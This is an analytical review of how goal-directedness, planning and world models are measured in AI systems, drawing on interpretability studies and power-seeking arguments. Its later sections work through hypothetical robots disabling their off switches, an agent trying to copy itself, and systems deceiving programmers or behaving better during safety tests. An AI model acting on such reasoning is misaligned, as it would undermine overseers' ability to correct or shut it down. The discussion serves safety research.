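When β is 0 the system acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. MEG is the predictive accuracy of the best-fitting β, compared with a random guess:

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log P(action taken) − log(1/number of actions)]

If there are several decisions, we add up their contributions. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and walks towards it 80 per cent of the time. Give cheese a utility of 1 and no cheese a utility of −1. The best fit is β = log 2, because exp(log 2) = 2, exp(−log 2) = 0.5, and 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. So:

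average log-probability = 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

MEG = −0.50 − log(1/2) = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that walks away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that walks towards it 80 per cent of the time, because avoiding the cheese that often is no more accidental than approaching it that often. One could give the mouse that avoids the cheese a negative score instead. A system always scores 0 for an outcome it cannot affect.

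Success at a hard task is stronger evidence of a goal than success at an easy one. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a grid where an agent had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it off course. When they enlarged the goal from one square to two, an optimal policy's goal-directedness score fell from 37.8 to 21.4, because more policies now did well by chance. They also had a program search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour. The score measured with that function fell only from about 34 to 32, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so still looked strongly directed towards a narrower goal.

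The measure cannot always distinguish what a system pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means. If the delivery robot's guarding of its off switch affects deliveries only by keeping the robot running, a theorem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* implies that its decision to guard the switch scores at least as high for staying on as for delivering parcels. A robot whose only goal is to deliver parcels could therefore look as though its real goal were survival. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the robot will guard its switch, but it matters a great deal if survival stops helping with deliveries.

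A high score is also easy to get, because MEG compares a goal only with random behaviour. Suppose a ball is rolling down a slope to the left, and we treat it as choosing between left and right at each moment. The goal of getting as low as possible predicts every "choice", so the ball gets the maximum score. Orseau and colleagues would compare this goal with a simple mechanical rule, which would predict the ball's movement just as well.

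The choice of outcome matters even more. Any system that behaves predictably has the highest possible MEG with respect to its own actions, because some utility function always favours exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. The score also depends on the situations a system encounters. Two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment.

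### Every behaviour fits some goal

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show how general this last difficulty is. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs and wants to find every combination of goals and beliefs that would make those responses rational.

They call each combination a "teleo-environment", an imaginary world that receives the system's actions, returns what the system senses, and sometimes produces a success signal that the system cannot see. The system's supposed goal is for success to happen at least once. If its behaviour makes success as likely as possible in that world, the theorist may describe the system as believing that it lives there and trying to succeed, even if that world is nothing like the real one.

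Every system fits such a description. For the ball, we can imagine a world in which it succeeds only if it rolls exactly as it does, which makes its behaviour uniquely optimal. Any system with deterministic behaviour has a teleo-environment in which that behaviour is the only optimal one. A system with random behaviour has no such teleo-environment, but it still fits a trivial description, such as a world where nothing it does makes any difference.

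Even the less trivial descriptions are odd, because McGregor and colleagues update the beliefs they attribute to a system as though it had learned that it hadn't succeeded, whether or not it had. They do so because a system that needs only one success should act as if it hasn't had one yet. Suppose that with probability 0.9 such a system succeeds on its first step and enters room X, and otherwise it fails and enters room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. Action A would bring success in X, and action B would bring success in Y. The system is probably in X, but a second success there would be worth nothing to it. If it takes A, its chance of succeeding at least once stays at 0.9, while B raises it to 1. So it should always take B, as if it were certain that it was in Y.

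These beliefs summarise a system's behaviour. McGregor and colleagues don't claim that the system thinks or reasons about them. They also recognise that their framework can't yet identify which of the many permissible descriptions are natural or useful, and they doubt that the trivial description would ever help to explain a real agent.

The result is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify agents from behaviour alone. It doesn't refute the method of *Agents and Devices*, which considers only four goals and therefore cannot use the trivial one, but the observer has to impose that restriction. Orseau and colleagues also discuss an ideal observer who considers all computable devices and gives shorter programs more weight. Even this observer has difficulty telling agents from devices, because a device's program can contain a planner. Describing an agent as a device then takes only a limited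 number of extra bits, however long the observer watches.

### Does it depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a reference frame. They take the essential properties of agency from earlier philosophical accounts and argue that each depends on a frame. Motion in physics is frame-dependent in this sense, since a passenger in a moving train is at rest relative to the seat but moving relative to the platform.

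The formal measures already involve several such choices, including where to draw the system's boundary (whether to include the thermostat's designers, for example), which outcomes to measure, and which rival descriptions to consider. Orseau and colleagues recorded one path on which the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned away and went to another. When they allowed agents to change their goals, the agent hypothesis made this path about 700 trillion times as probable as the device hypothesis did. When they allowed only fixed goals, the device hypothesis made the same path about a trillion times as probable as the agent hypothesis did.

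Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits the model someone has used to represent it. One of their main reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and we can always add another condition to the description.

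They also imagine a mouse in a grid without any cheese. The mouse might want cheese, but nothing it does affects whether it gets any, so its behaviour doesn't show what it wants. Its MEG score is 0. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. This answer helps realists, who think that systems have or lack goals regardless of what anyone can measure. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that having a goal just is being predictable in terms of one, unless we also count how the mouse would behave if there were cheese.

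*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* makes two other arguments that are weaker. The first is that with two mice that react to each other, the calculations can quickly become too large to carry out. But a quantity can be objective even if we can't compute it in practice. The second rests on an experiment in which Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Many different sets of weights can implement the same behaviour, so this is a reason to doubt that one classifier could read goals from any network. It is only weak evidence that the networks had nothing inside them that distinguished the tasks.

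The realist can accept that goals are relative to a frame but deny that they are up to the observer. The speed of a passenger on a moving train depends on what we measure it against, but anyone who says that the passenger is standing still relative to the platform is wrong. Dennett himself thought that the intentional stance picks out something objective. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics, and argued that they would still miss real patterns in what people do if they never thought of people as having beliefs and desires.

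Experiments can also rule out many of the competing descriptions. We can offer a mouse yellow soap to find out whether it wants cheese or just something yellow. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test by changing the ratio of keys to chests. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such changes could separate true goals from spurious ones, which stop predicting behaviour when conditions change.

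No series of experiments could rule out every possible refinement of a goal. For many purposes this doesn't matter, because two descriptions that differ only about circumstances the system will never meet lead to the same predictions. But arguments about AI risk concern rare circumstances, where a small difference between two descriptions might matter. We may lack the evidence to know which description is correct, even if the realist is right that one is. The two sides are closer on practical matters than they first appear. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful in appropriate settings, provided researchers make their assumptions clear.

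### What a positive verdict allows us to predict

The model-free learner came to take the detour past the interruption-disabling button every time. Measured against the outcome of reaching its destination, its choice gets the maximum MEG of 0.69, and so does the choice of a planner that understands the button. If the button stops working while the learner is still learning, it will eventually change its route, so the learner, including its learning process, is an agent by the standard of Kenton and colleagues.

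We can reasonably predict from this that the learner will keep reaching its destination while conditions stay the same and will recover from changes it has time to learn about, but not that it will pull an unfamiliar lever that has the same effect as the button. It doesn't plan, and it has no concept of interruption or of power over people.

Establishing that a system has a goal therefore meets only part of what Carlsmith's prediction requires. It identifies an objective, or something that functions as one, so we can ask whether power would serve it. The prediction also requires the system to plan towards that objective in the situation at hand and to be able to recognise what power would do. Meeting Bent's stricter definition would establish more of this, since it includes planning and a representation of the environment, but to apply that definition we would have to find out whether the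 system plans.

A low MEG score also doesn't mean that a system is safe. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score can be misleadingly low if the system is pursuing an outcome that nobody thought to measure. A planner pursuing such an outcome could score low on every variable in the test and still understand what the lever is for.

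## How to tell planning from learned habit

Under Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning, a system plans if what it does is "close enough" to choosing actions by their modelled outcomes to justify the same predictions. Evidence that a system has a goal is not enough to show whether it plans.

Carlsmith counts MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, as an agentic planner by this standard. He also counts AlphaGo, its successor AlphaZero and, as far as he understands them, various self-driving cars. He excludes thermostats, bottle caps, forest fires, balls rolling downhill and robots that twitch at random, because they don't use anything like a model of the world to pursue the outcomes they cause. He leaves open whether AlphaStar qualifies, since it may or may not represent the long-term consequences of its actions. He also leaves open the case of GPT-3,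 an early OpenAI language model, which might do something like planning as it produces text, though the text might not show it.

The unclear cases, like the hide-and-seek agents, are trained networks whose designers did not build in a search through future moves. Asking whether such a network "just follows rules" doesn't help. Carlsmith points out that all complex thinking consists of many simple steps, so a trip to New York could also result from many if-then rules. He doesn't assume it will be easy to tell whether a system plans.

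If our test for planning includes whether a system seeks power when power would help, then "planners seek power" is true by definition, and we would have to see a system seek power before we could call it a planner. We can avoid this circularity by testing for planning with other predictions. For example, we could check whether a delivery robot finds new routes and drops errands that have become pointless, and then predict that it will guard its off switch if this would help with deliveries. That prediction could be false. Carlsmith's imaginary grid system never considers plans that involve power, but it might pass every other test of planning. When we predict that the robot will guard its off switch, we therefore assume that it plans about the switch in the same way that it plans about deliveries.

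### Tests from animal psychology

Psychologists face a similar problem with rats. A rat may press a lever because it foresees getting food, or because pressing has been rewarded before. To find out which, experimenters change something and watch how the rat responds.

One method is outcome devaluation. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, then made them dislike the pellets by giving them a drug that caused nausea. When returned to the lever, these rats pressed less than rats that still liked the pellets. The experimenters delivered no pellets during this test, so the rats could not learn from it that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Adams also found that rats with much longer training kept pressing almost as much as before, apparently because practice had turned an action guided by foresight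 into a habit.

Contingency tests change whether an action produces an outcome but keep the outcome attractive. For example, the experimenter may deliver food pellets just as often when the rat doesn't press the lever. Rats have to learn this from experience, but we can often show the change to an artificial agent. In hide-and-seek, we could make the ramps visibly useless to the seekers.

Other tests check whether an animal learned something before it had any use for it. In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days with no food in it. Once food appeared at the end, these rats soon did as well as rats that had found food there every day. This is called latent learning. The earlier robot with a table of values could not do it, because without reward each update moves its values towards 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so it would learn nothing from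 ten days of wandering. In a related test, the experimenter blocks the usual route and sees whether the animal takes the best detour without first trying the others.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose that a robot stores a prediction of where each action leads, instead of a single value. For picking up the key, it predicts that the door will open, discounted to 0.9 because this happens one step later. It then multiplies this prediction by what an open door is currently worth:

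value of picking up the key = 0.9 × value of opening the door

If we tell this robot that the door no longer leads to a reward, the value falls to 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the robot immediately stops fetching the key. If we instead tell it that someone has changed the lock, it can't use the information, because its stored prediction doesn't include locks. The value stays at 0.9 until enough failed trips have corrected the prediction. Researchers call this kind of stored prediction a successor representation. It makes the robot behave like a planner in the devaluation test but like a habit learner in the contingency test.

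| Change, with no time to relearn | Table of values | Successor representation | Planner whose model covers the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome loses its value | Carries on | Stops | Stops |
| The action no longer produces the outcome | Carries on | Carries on | Stops |
| The usual route closes | Tries it anyway | Tries it anyway | Takes the best detour |
| A reward appears after unrewarded exploration | Learns from scratch | Has a rough idea of the way | Takes the best route |

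Detour tests matter most for predictions about power, because those predictions concern unfamiliar opportunities. Devaluation tests are less informative for artificial agents than for rats, since many game-playing networks have no input through which they could learn that winning has lost its value. AlphaZero plans, but it would keep playing for checkmate whatever we told it. An agent can also pass a test without planning. If the lock was often changed during training, a network might simply have learned a habit of checking it first, so the test has to use a change that training did not cover.

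### A puzzle that punishes poor planning

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. One wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on the game with an ordinary model-free method. They reasoned that a planner should handle a huge variety of layouts, learn from relatively little data, and perform better with more time to compute.

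The main network built by Guez and colleagues processed the board three times before each move and kept a memory between moves. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 per cent of new levels, while a network with a built-in component for simulating future moves solved 84 per cent. When they trained the main network on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on those it had practised. For a smaller version, the gap was 33.5 points. The larger network, trained on levels with four boxes, lost only 3.5 per cent of its performance on levels with seven.

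To test the effect of thinking time, the researchers forced the player to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. On harder levels, this raised the success rate by about 5 per cent, even though the network received no new information. A simpler network with memory did not improve.

Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. They ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. The network would qualify by Carlsmith's standard if it still imitated the planner well in the situations we want to make predictions about. Behaviour in Sokoban alone cannot establish that it would, because a large collection of learned rules of thumb might also handle new levels and benefit from extra time.

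### Reading and changing a network's plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same type. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

They searched for plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read specific information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off the square, and which way. The smallest probes had only 160 adjustable numbers, so they could hardly have solved the puzzles themselves, and they did far better than probes that received the board instead of the network's activity. When drawn on the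 board, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes a step was missing.

These routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network first laid out an obvious route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. These cases are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but they are selected examples, so they are weaker than the evidence that the plans exist. In a more systematic test, the researchers made the player wait for five steps, and the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate. We would expect this if the network used the time to improve its plan.

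To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally chose the short route. They then altered its activity at the squares along that route, adding the pattern that the probe had associated with "never step here". At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for moving in that direction. In other levels they did the same for the route of a box. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the network solved the level by the long route, broken down by which of its three layers they altered.

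| Alteration | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, patterns from trained probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's route, random patterns | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, patterns from trained probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random patterns were about as strong as the probe's and worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can drive the player off it. The clearest comparison is therefore for boxes in the third layer, where random patterns almost never worked. There, the probe's patterns seem to have changed the plan rather than just disrupted the network.

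Bush and colleagues also give examples of the network planning in levels where walls appeared and disappeared. This is close to a detour test in which we can observe the plan. In copies of the network saved during training, readable plans and the ability to benefit from thinking time appeared at about the same point.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar network. The benefit of extra thinking time emerged within the first 70 million steps of training, then grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. The network may have learned to solve medium levels without the extra time, a little like Adams's rats, whose behaviour depended less on foresight after long practice. A later study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), found that particular parts of its memory directly represent how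 strongly the player or a box tends to move in each direction.

This evidence comes mainly from one puzzle and one type of network, whose internal grid matches the layout of the board. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Their method could help test whether the hide-and-seek agents plan. Researchers could search a hider's network activity for a prediction of the seeker's route over the ramp, alter that prediction, and see whether the hider still locks the ramp.

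### Looking ahead in chess

Sokoban networks of this kind get several rounds of computation per move and can carry a plan from one move to the next. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that gets only one pass through its layers and has no memory. The network proposes moves for Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program that also searches through future positions. The researchers switched this search off. The network alone still plays at a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

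"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not, since these were the most likely to need calculation. In a typical puzzle, the player sacrifices a knight, the opponent captures it, and the player gives checkmate with a rook. If the network looks ahead, its internal activations should represent the rook's move before it chooses the knight's.

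The network stores separate information for each of the 64 squares. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues slightly altered the position so that the best move was different, then copied the stored information for one square from the altered position into the original. When they did this in the tenth layer for the square where the rook would land two turns later, the network gave the correct first move a much lower probability. The average drop was equivalent to a fall from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the first move's landing square and the square they had altered, had less than a third of this effect on average, measured in log odds.

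They also found components that carry information between squares in the pattern of a particular piece's moves. In the example, they could stop the network from using information about what the rook would do after it landed. Blocking information in this way greatly reduced the network's confidence in the correct first move in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tried, while similar blocks for other types of piece had little effect. A probe identified the player's next move after the opponent's reply with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

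This is good evidence that the network looks ahead to where a move leads. It is less clear that the network plans in the full sense, because Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play. They also chose unusually difficult positions, so the network may rely on rules of thumb in most games. Its training also bears on the question about imitation that Guez and colleagues raised, because it learned from the results of an earlier program's search and apparently learned to look ahead somewhat itself.

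*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network loses a correct solution, to test whether this kind of look-ahead fails or something overrides it. It concludes that learned preferences for certain moves can override the look-ahead. Finding a plan inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do.

### Planned rhymes in language models

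In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that before the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku started the second line of a couplet, its internal activity already represented words that could end the line. When the researchers suppressed one of these words or inserted another, the model often wrote a different line that led up to the new ending. Because a language model produces text one small piece at a time, it could instead have written the line almost to the end and only then looked for a rhyme.

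*What's the plan?* (2026) separates this ability into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents the rhyme in advance. In backward planning, it chooses the words in between so that they lead to the rhyme, just as a model about to write "elephant" has to write "an" before it rather than "a". The paper reports evidence of planning in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and it finds that altering the models' internal activity changed both forward and backward planning.

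*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) casts more doubt on the second part. The Qwen-3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters changed their rhyme when the researchers altered the internal representation of it. The researchers then removed the alteration but kept the words the models had written under its influence. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time, so those words had done little to prepare for the new one. The figure is somewhat inflated because the test used only couplets that the models had rhymed successfully, but the study found no strong backward planning. A planner in Carlsmith's sense should choose its steps for where they lead, which is much more than keeping a rhyme in reserve.

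Probes can also find information that a model doesn't use. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore sets two standards for a location inside a model. The location contains a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can read the upcoming rhyme there much better than elsewhere. It is a "causally active planning site" only if replacing its activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme redirects the output towards that rhyme. If a probe could read a plan to gain power, that alone would meet only the first standard.

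### What a general agent must know

Experiments like these examine one network at a time, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any agent capable of many tasks must have learned how its environment works.

Their agent receives a goal and the history so far, then chooses an action. A goal may be a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine or find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. The environment must have finitely many states, fixed rules, at least two actions, and a way to get from any state to any other. The agent must see the complete state.

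The proof recovers a world model from the agent's choices between incompatible goals. In a simplified example, the mouse on the icy floor ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75. The mouse must choose right 100 times, and its first action commits it to one of two ways to succeed: ending up on the right at most k times, or more than k times. A competent mouse should commit to "more than k" if k is 74 or less, and to "at most k" if k is 75 or more. By trying different values of k and seeing where the mouse switches, we learn that the probability is about 0.75, without looking inside the mouse. A less competent mouse will sometimes choose wrongly when its chances are nearly equal, which makes the estimate less exact.

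For an event with true probability P, the theorem guarantees that:

error in the estimate ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P = 0.75 and the failure rate is 0.1, an agent that can handle goals of depth 51 must yield an estimate of P within about 0.09 of the true value. At depth 5,001, the estimate must be within about 0.009. An agent that succeeds at longer tasks must therefore contain more accurate information about its environment, whether or not its designers gave it a model of it.

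This conclusion does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Suppose the mouse only wants to end up on the right after a single step. It should choose right whether this works 51 per cent of the time or 99 per cent, so we cannot infer the probability from its choice. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that the policy of an optimal agent with only such goals need not reveal anything about the probabilities. An agent's policy for longer goals does reveal them, because the agent has to weigh one chain of events against another.

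The researchers also tried their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth tested, these agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem does not cover agents with only one goal, so it doesn't apply to the robot that fetches keys from habit or settle whether AlphaStar or the hide-and-seek agents have world models. Richens and colleagues make clear that it also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. An enormous table listing a good action for every goal and history would contain a world model in their sense, even though an agent using it would only look up actions. That agent might still count as a planner by Carlsmith's standard, because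 we could predict its behaviour in that environment by assuming that it planned.

The theorem also leaves a gap for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the agent that can handle goals of depth 51 may have an error of up to about 0.007, almost seven times the probability itself. The agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still meet the theorem's requirements. An unusual opportunity to gain power might be such an event.

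### Writing a plan and acting on one

A language model can write out a plan, but the results the plan describes need not have influenced the choice of words, as with the business plan in Carlsmith's example. Planned rhymes do not change this much, because the end of a line is part of the text, not an effect of the text on the world. Carlsmith allows, however, that training a model to predict text could in principle produce behaviour driven by planning.

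The case is different when a model writes a plan and then acts on it with tools, reading its own text as it goes. Suppose it has to get someone to a meeting in another city, and its plan begins with booking a train. We can edit the plan to begin with booking a flight and see which ticket the model buys. If it still buys the train ticket, the written plan was not controlling its actions. If it buys the plane ticket, the plan was controlling them, but we still don't know why the model originally chose the train. It may have predicted that the train would arrive on time, or it may have written "book a train" because plans for such trips usually start that way.

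To find out, we can change the facts before the model writes its plan, and leave the plan itself unedited. If we mention a rail strike, a model that chooses plans by their outcomes should no longer choose the train. Many texts describe people changing their travel plans because of a rail strike, so a more unusual obstacle would be a better test. A model that passed both tests across many unusual obstacles would behave much like Carlsmith's human traveller, at least on this task. It would not need objectives of its own between tasks, because Carlsmith allows that a system may not be an agentic planner until someone gives it something to do.

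## How much of the world a planner must understand

A planner can choose only among plans that its world model can represent. This suggests that it can deliberately seek only the kinds of power its model covers. If so, we need to know both how well a planner plans and which switches, resources and people its model includes.

### A planner that knows only the board

A chess engine chooses a move by searching sequences of legal moves and scoring the positions they lead to. Many older engines give points for material (the pieces a player still has) and mobility (the number of moves those pieces can make). Both are forms of power within the game. An extra queen helps a player who wants checkmate, and it would also help one who only wanted to promote a pawn or keep a particular knight alive. Mobility is close to Carlsmith's idea of power as more options.

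When programmers write these points into the score by hand, the engine hasn't learned on its own that queens are useful. AlphaGo is a better example because it chose moves by their estimated chance of winning, regardless of the margin. Territory decides who wins at Go, so AlphaGo took it as a means to winning, but when it was ahead it would give some up if that made winning more likely.

AlphaGo did nothing comparable off the board, since its models are, in Carlsmith's words, "limited to the Go board". A faster processor might let such an engine look twenty moves ahead instead of fifteen, but it would still consider only moves in the game, so better planning alone doesn't widen the range of things it can seek.

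*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, turns this into an objection to Omohundro. It argues that a chess program's goals "only have meaning relative to the search space" in which its designers defined them, so the program cannot, by definition, pursue them outside that space. This is right about ordinary engines, but Omohundro is describing a different kind of system. His argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) depends on the fact that "being turned off means that you play no chess", which an ordinary engine's model doesn't contain. The robot that Omohundro (2008) had in mind, which would break into other machines and copy itself, must have a model that covers machines as well as chess pieces.

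Even an ordinary chess engine's behaviour can reflect facts outside its model. Suppose a rare opening crashes a rival program, and a crash counts as a win. An engine that learns to score positions from past results will rate that opening highly, and its search will steer towards it. The engine gains an advantage by disabling another program, although its model contains only chess. Like the learners that came to avoid an off switch through trial and error, it has no model of why the behaviour works, so we shouldn't expect it to find a new way to crash its rival.

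A planner's model can also grow with experience, as MuZero's model of a game does. A planner that treats its model as incomplete may explore because unfamiliar objects sometimes prove useful, and it could then come to seek power that its original model didn't cover. The limit therefore applies only to what a planner can deliberately seek with its current model.

### What the coffee robot has to know

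Stuart Russell's best-known example is a robot that fetches coffee. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) quotes him as saying "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In an online exchange with other AI researchers, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he describes a small Markov decision process in which an agent earns reward only for fetching coffee. A "human" in this world has some chance of switching the agent off, and the agent can press a button that switches off the human. Russell points out that the optimal agent will press the button, however small the chance of being switched off, even though it has no survival instinct or desire for power.

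An optimal policy acts as if it knew everything in the decision process, so this example doesn't show what a robot with less knowledge would do. Russell's "however small" also requires that pressing the button cost nothing. Suppose that the coffee is worth 1, that the human switches the robot off on 10 per cent of trips, and that going to the button costs 0.02:

value of going straight to the coffee = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

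value of pressing the button first = 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

The robot presses the button. If the human intervened on only 1 per cent of trips, going straight to the coffee would be worth 0.99 and the robot would not press it.

To make this calculation, the robot must know that the off switch exists, what the switch does, how the robot could affect whether it is used, and how being switched off would affect the robot's chances of getting the coffee. The table shows what happens if we remove one of these pieces of knowledge and leave the rest.

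| Missing knowledge | What the robot predicts | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| That the switch exists | It will always reach the coffee | All precautions against being switched off |
| What the switch does | Someone may use the switch, but it will carry on | All precautions, although it foresees someone using the switch |
| How it could affect the switch's use | The human may switch it off, and the button makes no difference | Pressing the button, though it may still hurry |
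| How this bears on the objective | The button would keep it running, but the coffee will arrive either way | Any reason to press the button |

In three of these cases the robot is certain it will get the coffee, so pressing the button would only lower the value from 1 to 0.98. The robot that doesn't know what the button does, however, knows it has a problem. Like the earlier planner whose model left out a button's effect, it expects visiting the button only to lower the value. But it may take a route that avoids people, and if it can explore, it has a reason to try unfamiliar buttons. Designers who rely on its ignorance therefore need it not to learn what the button does.

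Having all four pieces of knowledge puts a planner in a position to see the value of the button, though it might still never consider pressing it, like Carlsmith's imaginary grid system. More knowledge can even count against pressing. The robot in *The Off-Switch Game* wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that coffee would do the human good worth 1, and a 40 per cent chance that it would do harm worth 1. The human knows which, and will switch the robot off only if the coffee would be harmful. Then:

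value of disabling the switch and fetching the coffee = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

value of leaving the switch alone = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

The robot leaves the switch alone because it treats being switched off as a sign that fetching the coffee would have been a mistake. This works only if the human is reasonably good at deciding. With these numbers, the robot would have a reason to disable the switch if the human made the right choice less than 60 per cent of the time. It also works only for a robot with this objective. Russell's robot cares only about coffee, so it could understand the human's reasons perfectly and still disable the switch.

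### A planner with a false model

Suppose the robot believes a red lever will disable its off switch, but the lever opens a window instead. The robot pulls it for the reason Russell gives and gains nothing. Strictly speaking, this isn't instrumental power-seeking, which has to gain or keep power, but it is good evidence that the robot would pull a lever that worked. Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness requires the planner's model of the world to be reasonably accurate, so this robot lacks awareness of what the lever does. A planner can therefore try to keep power without that awareness, though it is unlikely to succeed.

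False beliefs can also lead a planner to seek power when it has no incentive to do so. If the human never uses the off switch but the robot expects them to use it on 10 per cent of trips, the robot will accept a loss of 0.02 to press the button and gain nothing. A robot can also make the opposite error and gain power without seeking it, for example if it pulls a lever to start the coffee machine and unknowingly cuts the wire to its own off switch.

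A planner can deliberately seek power only in ways that its model of the world represents, whether or not that model is right. For example, an AI agent might run a command that it believes will copy it to another computer, when the command only copies an empty folder. Nothing harmful happens, so someone who monitors only outcomes for power-seeking would not see that the agent had tried.

### Big-picture and situational awareness

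The coffee robot needs to know about only one switch. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith credits with a concept close to his own, had much broader knowledge in mind. According to Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an agent that chooses actions by their consequences should naturally develop many convergent instrumental strategies once it understands that it is an AI running on a computer, that its programmers are agents whose behaviour it can model, and that it is part of a complicated real world that matters to its goals.

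Knowing each of these facts makes new plans possible. An AI system that realises it can't act once the computer is off will by default start to look for ways to prevent this. If it can also model its programmers as having beliefs and goals, it may look for ways to make them decide against shutting it down, or to keep them from learning things that would make them do it. Arbital therefore argues that, by the time a system realises these things, researchers should have a way to stop it from resisting shutdown or deceiving its programmers. On this account, the threshold is the point at which the system starts to look for a way to affect the off switch, whether or not it finds one.

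The system could be taught this knowledge by its programmers, learn it unaided if it is general enough, or improve itself until it is that general. Arbital's remark that current algorithms are nowhere near being able to reason usefully about the big picture is from an earlier period. Language models can now easily discuss all four facts because people have written so much about them.

Situational awareness overlaps with this idea but focuses more on the system itself. Fronsdal and Lindner (2024), in *MISR*, cite several researchers who emphasise different aspects of it. Ajeya Cotra describes a cluster of skills that includes understanding which outside forces shaped you and which other actors have power over you. Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann stress a system's ability to identify which of its general knowledge is relevant to its own situation and to apply it when choosing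 actions. Lukas Berglund and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which a model is situationally aware if it is aware that it is a model and can recognise whether it is being tested or is in real use.

On the narrow definition, a system could have situational awareness without strategic awareness. A customer-service model might know that it is a language model and recognise test conversations by their stilted phrasing, but have little idea what anyone could do with a cloud-computing account and never use such knowledge to plan. A system could also have strategic awareness without situational awareness. An investment planner might have an excellent model of companies, governments and data centres, predict what owning each would let it do, and buy them accordingly. But it might represent itself only as "the fund", with no idea that it is a trained network that engineers could retrain.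 This planner might bribe a regulator, but it would have no reason to behave better during a safety test, because it wouldn't know that such tests exist.

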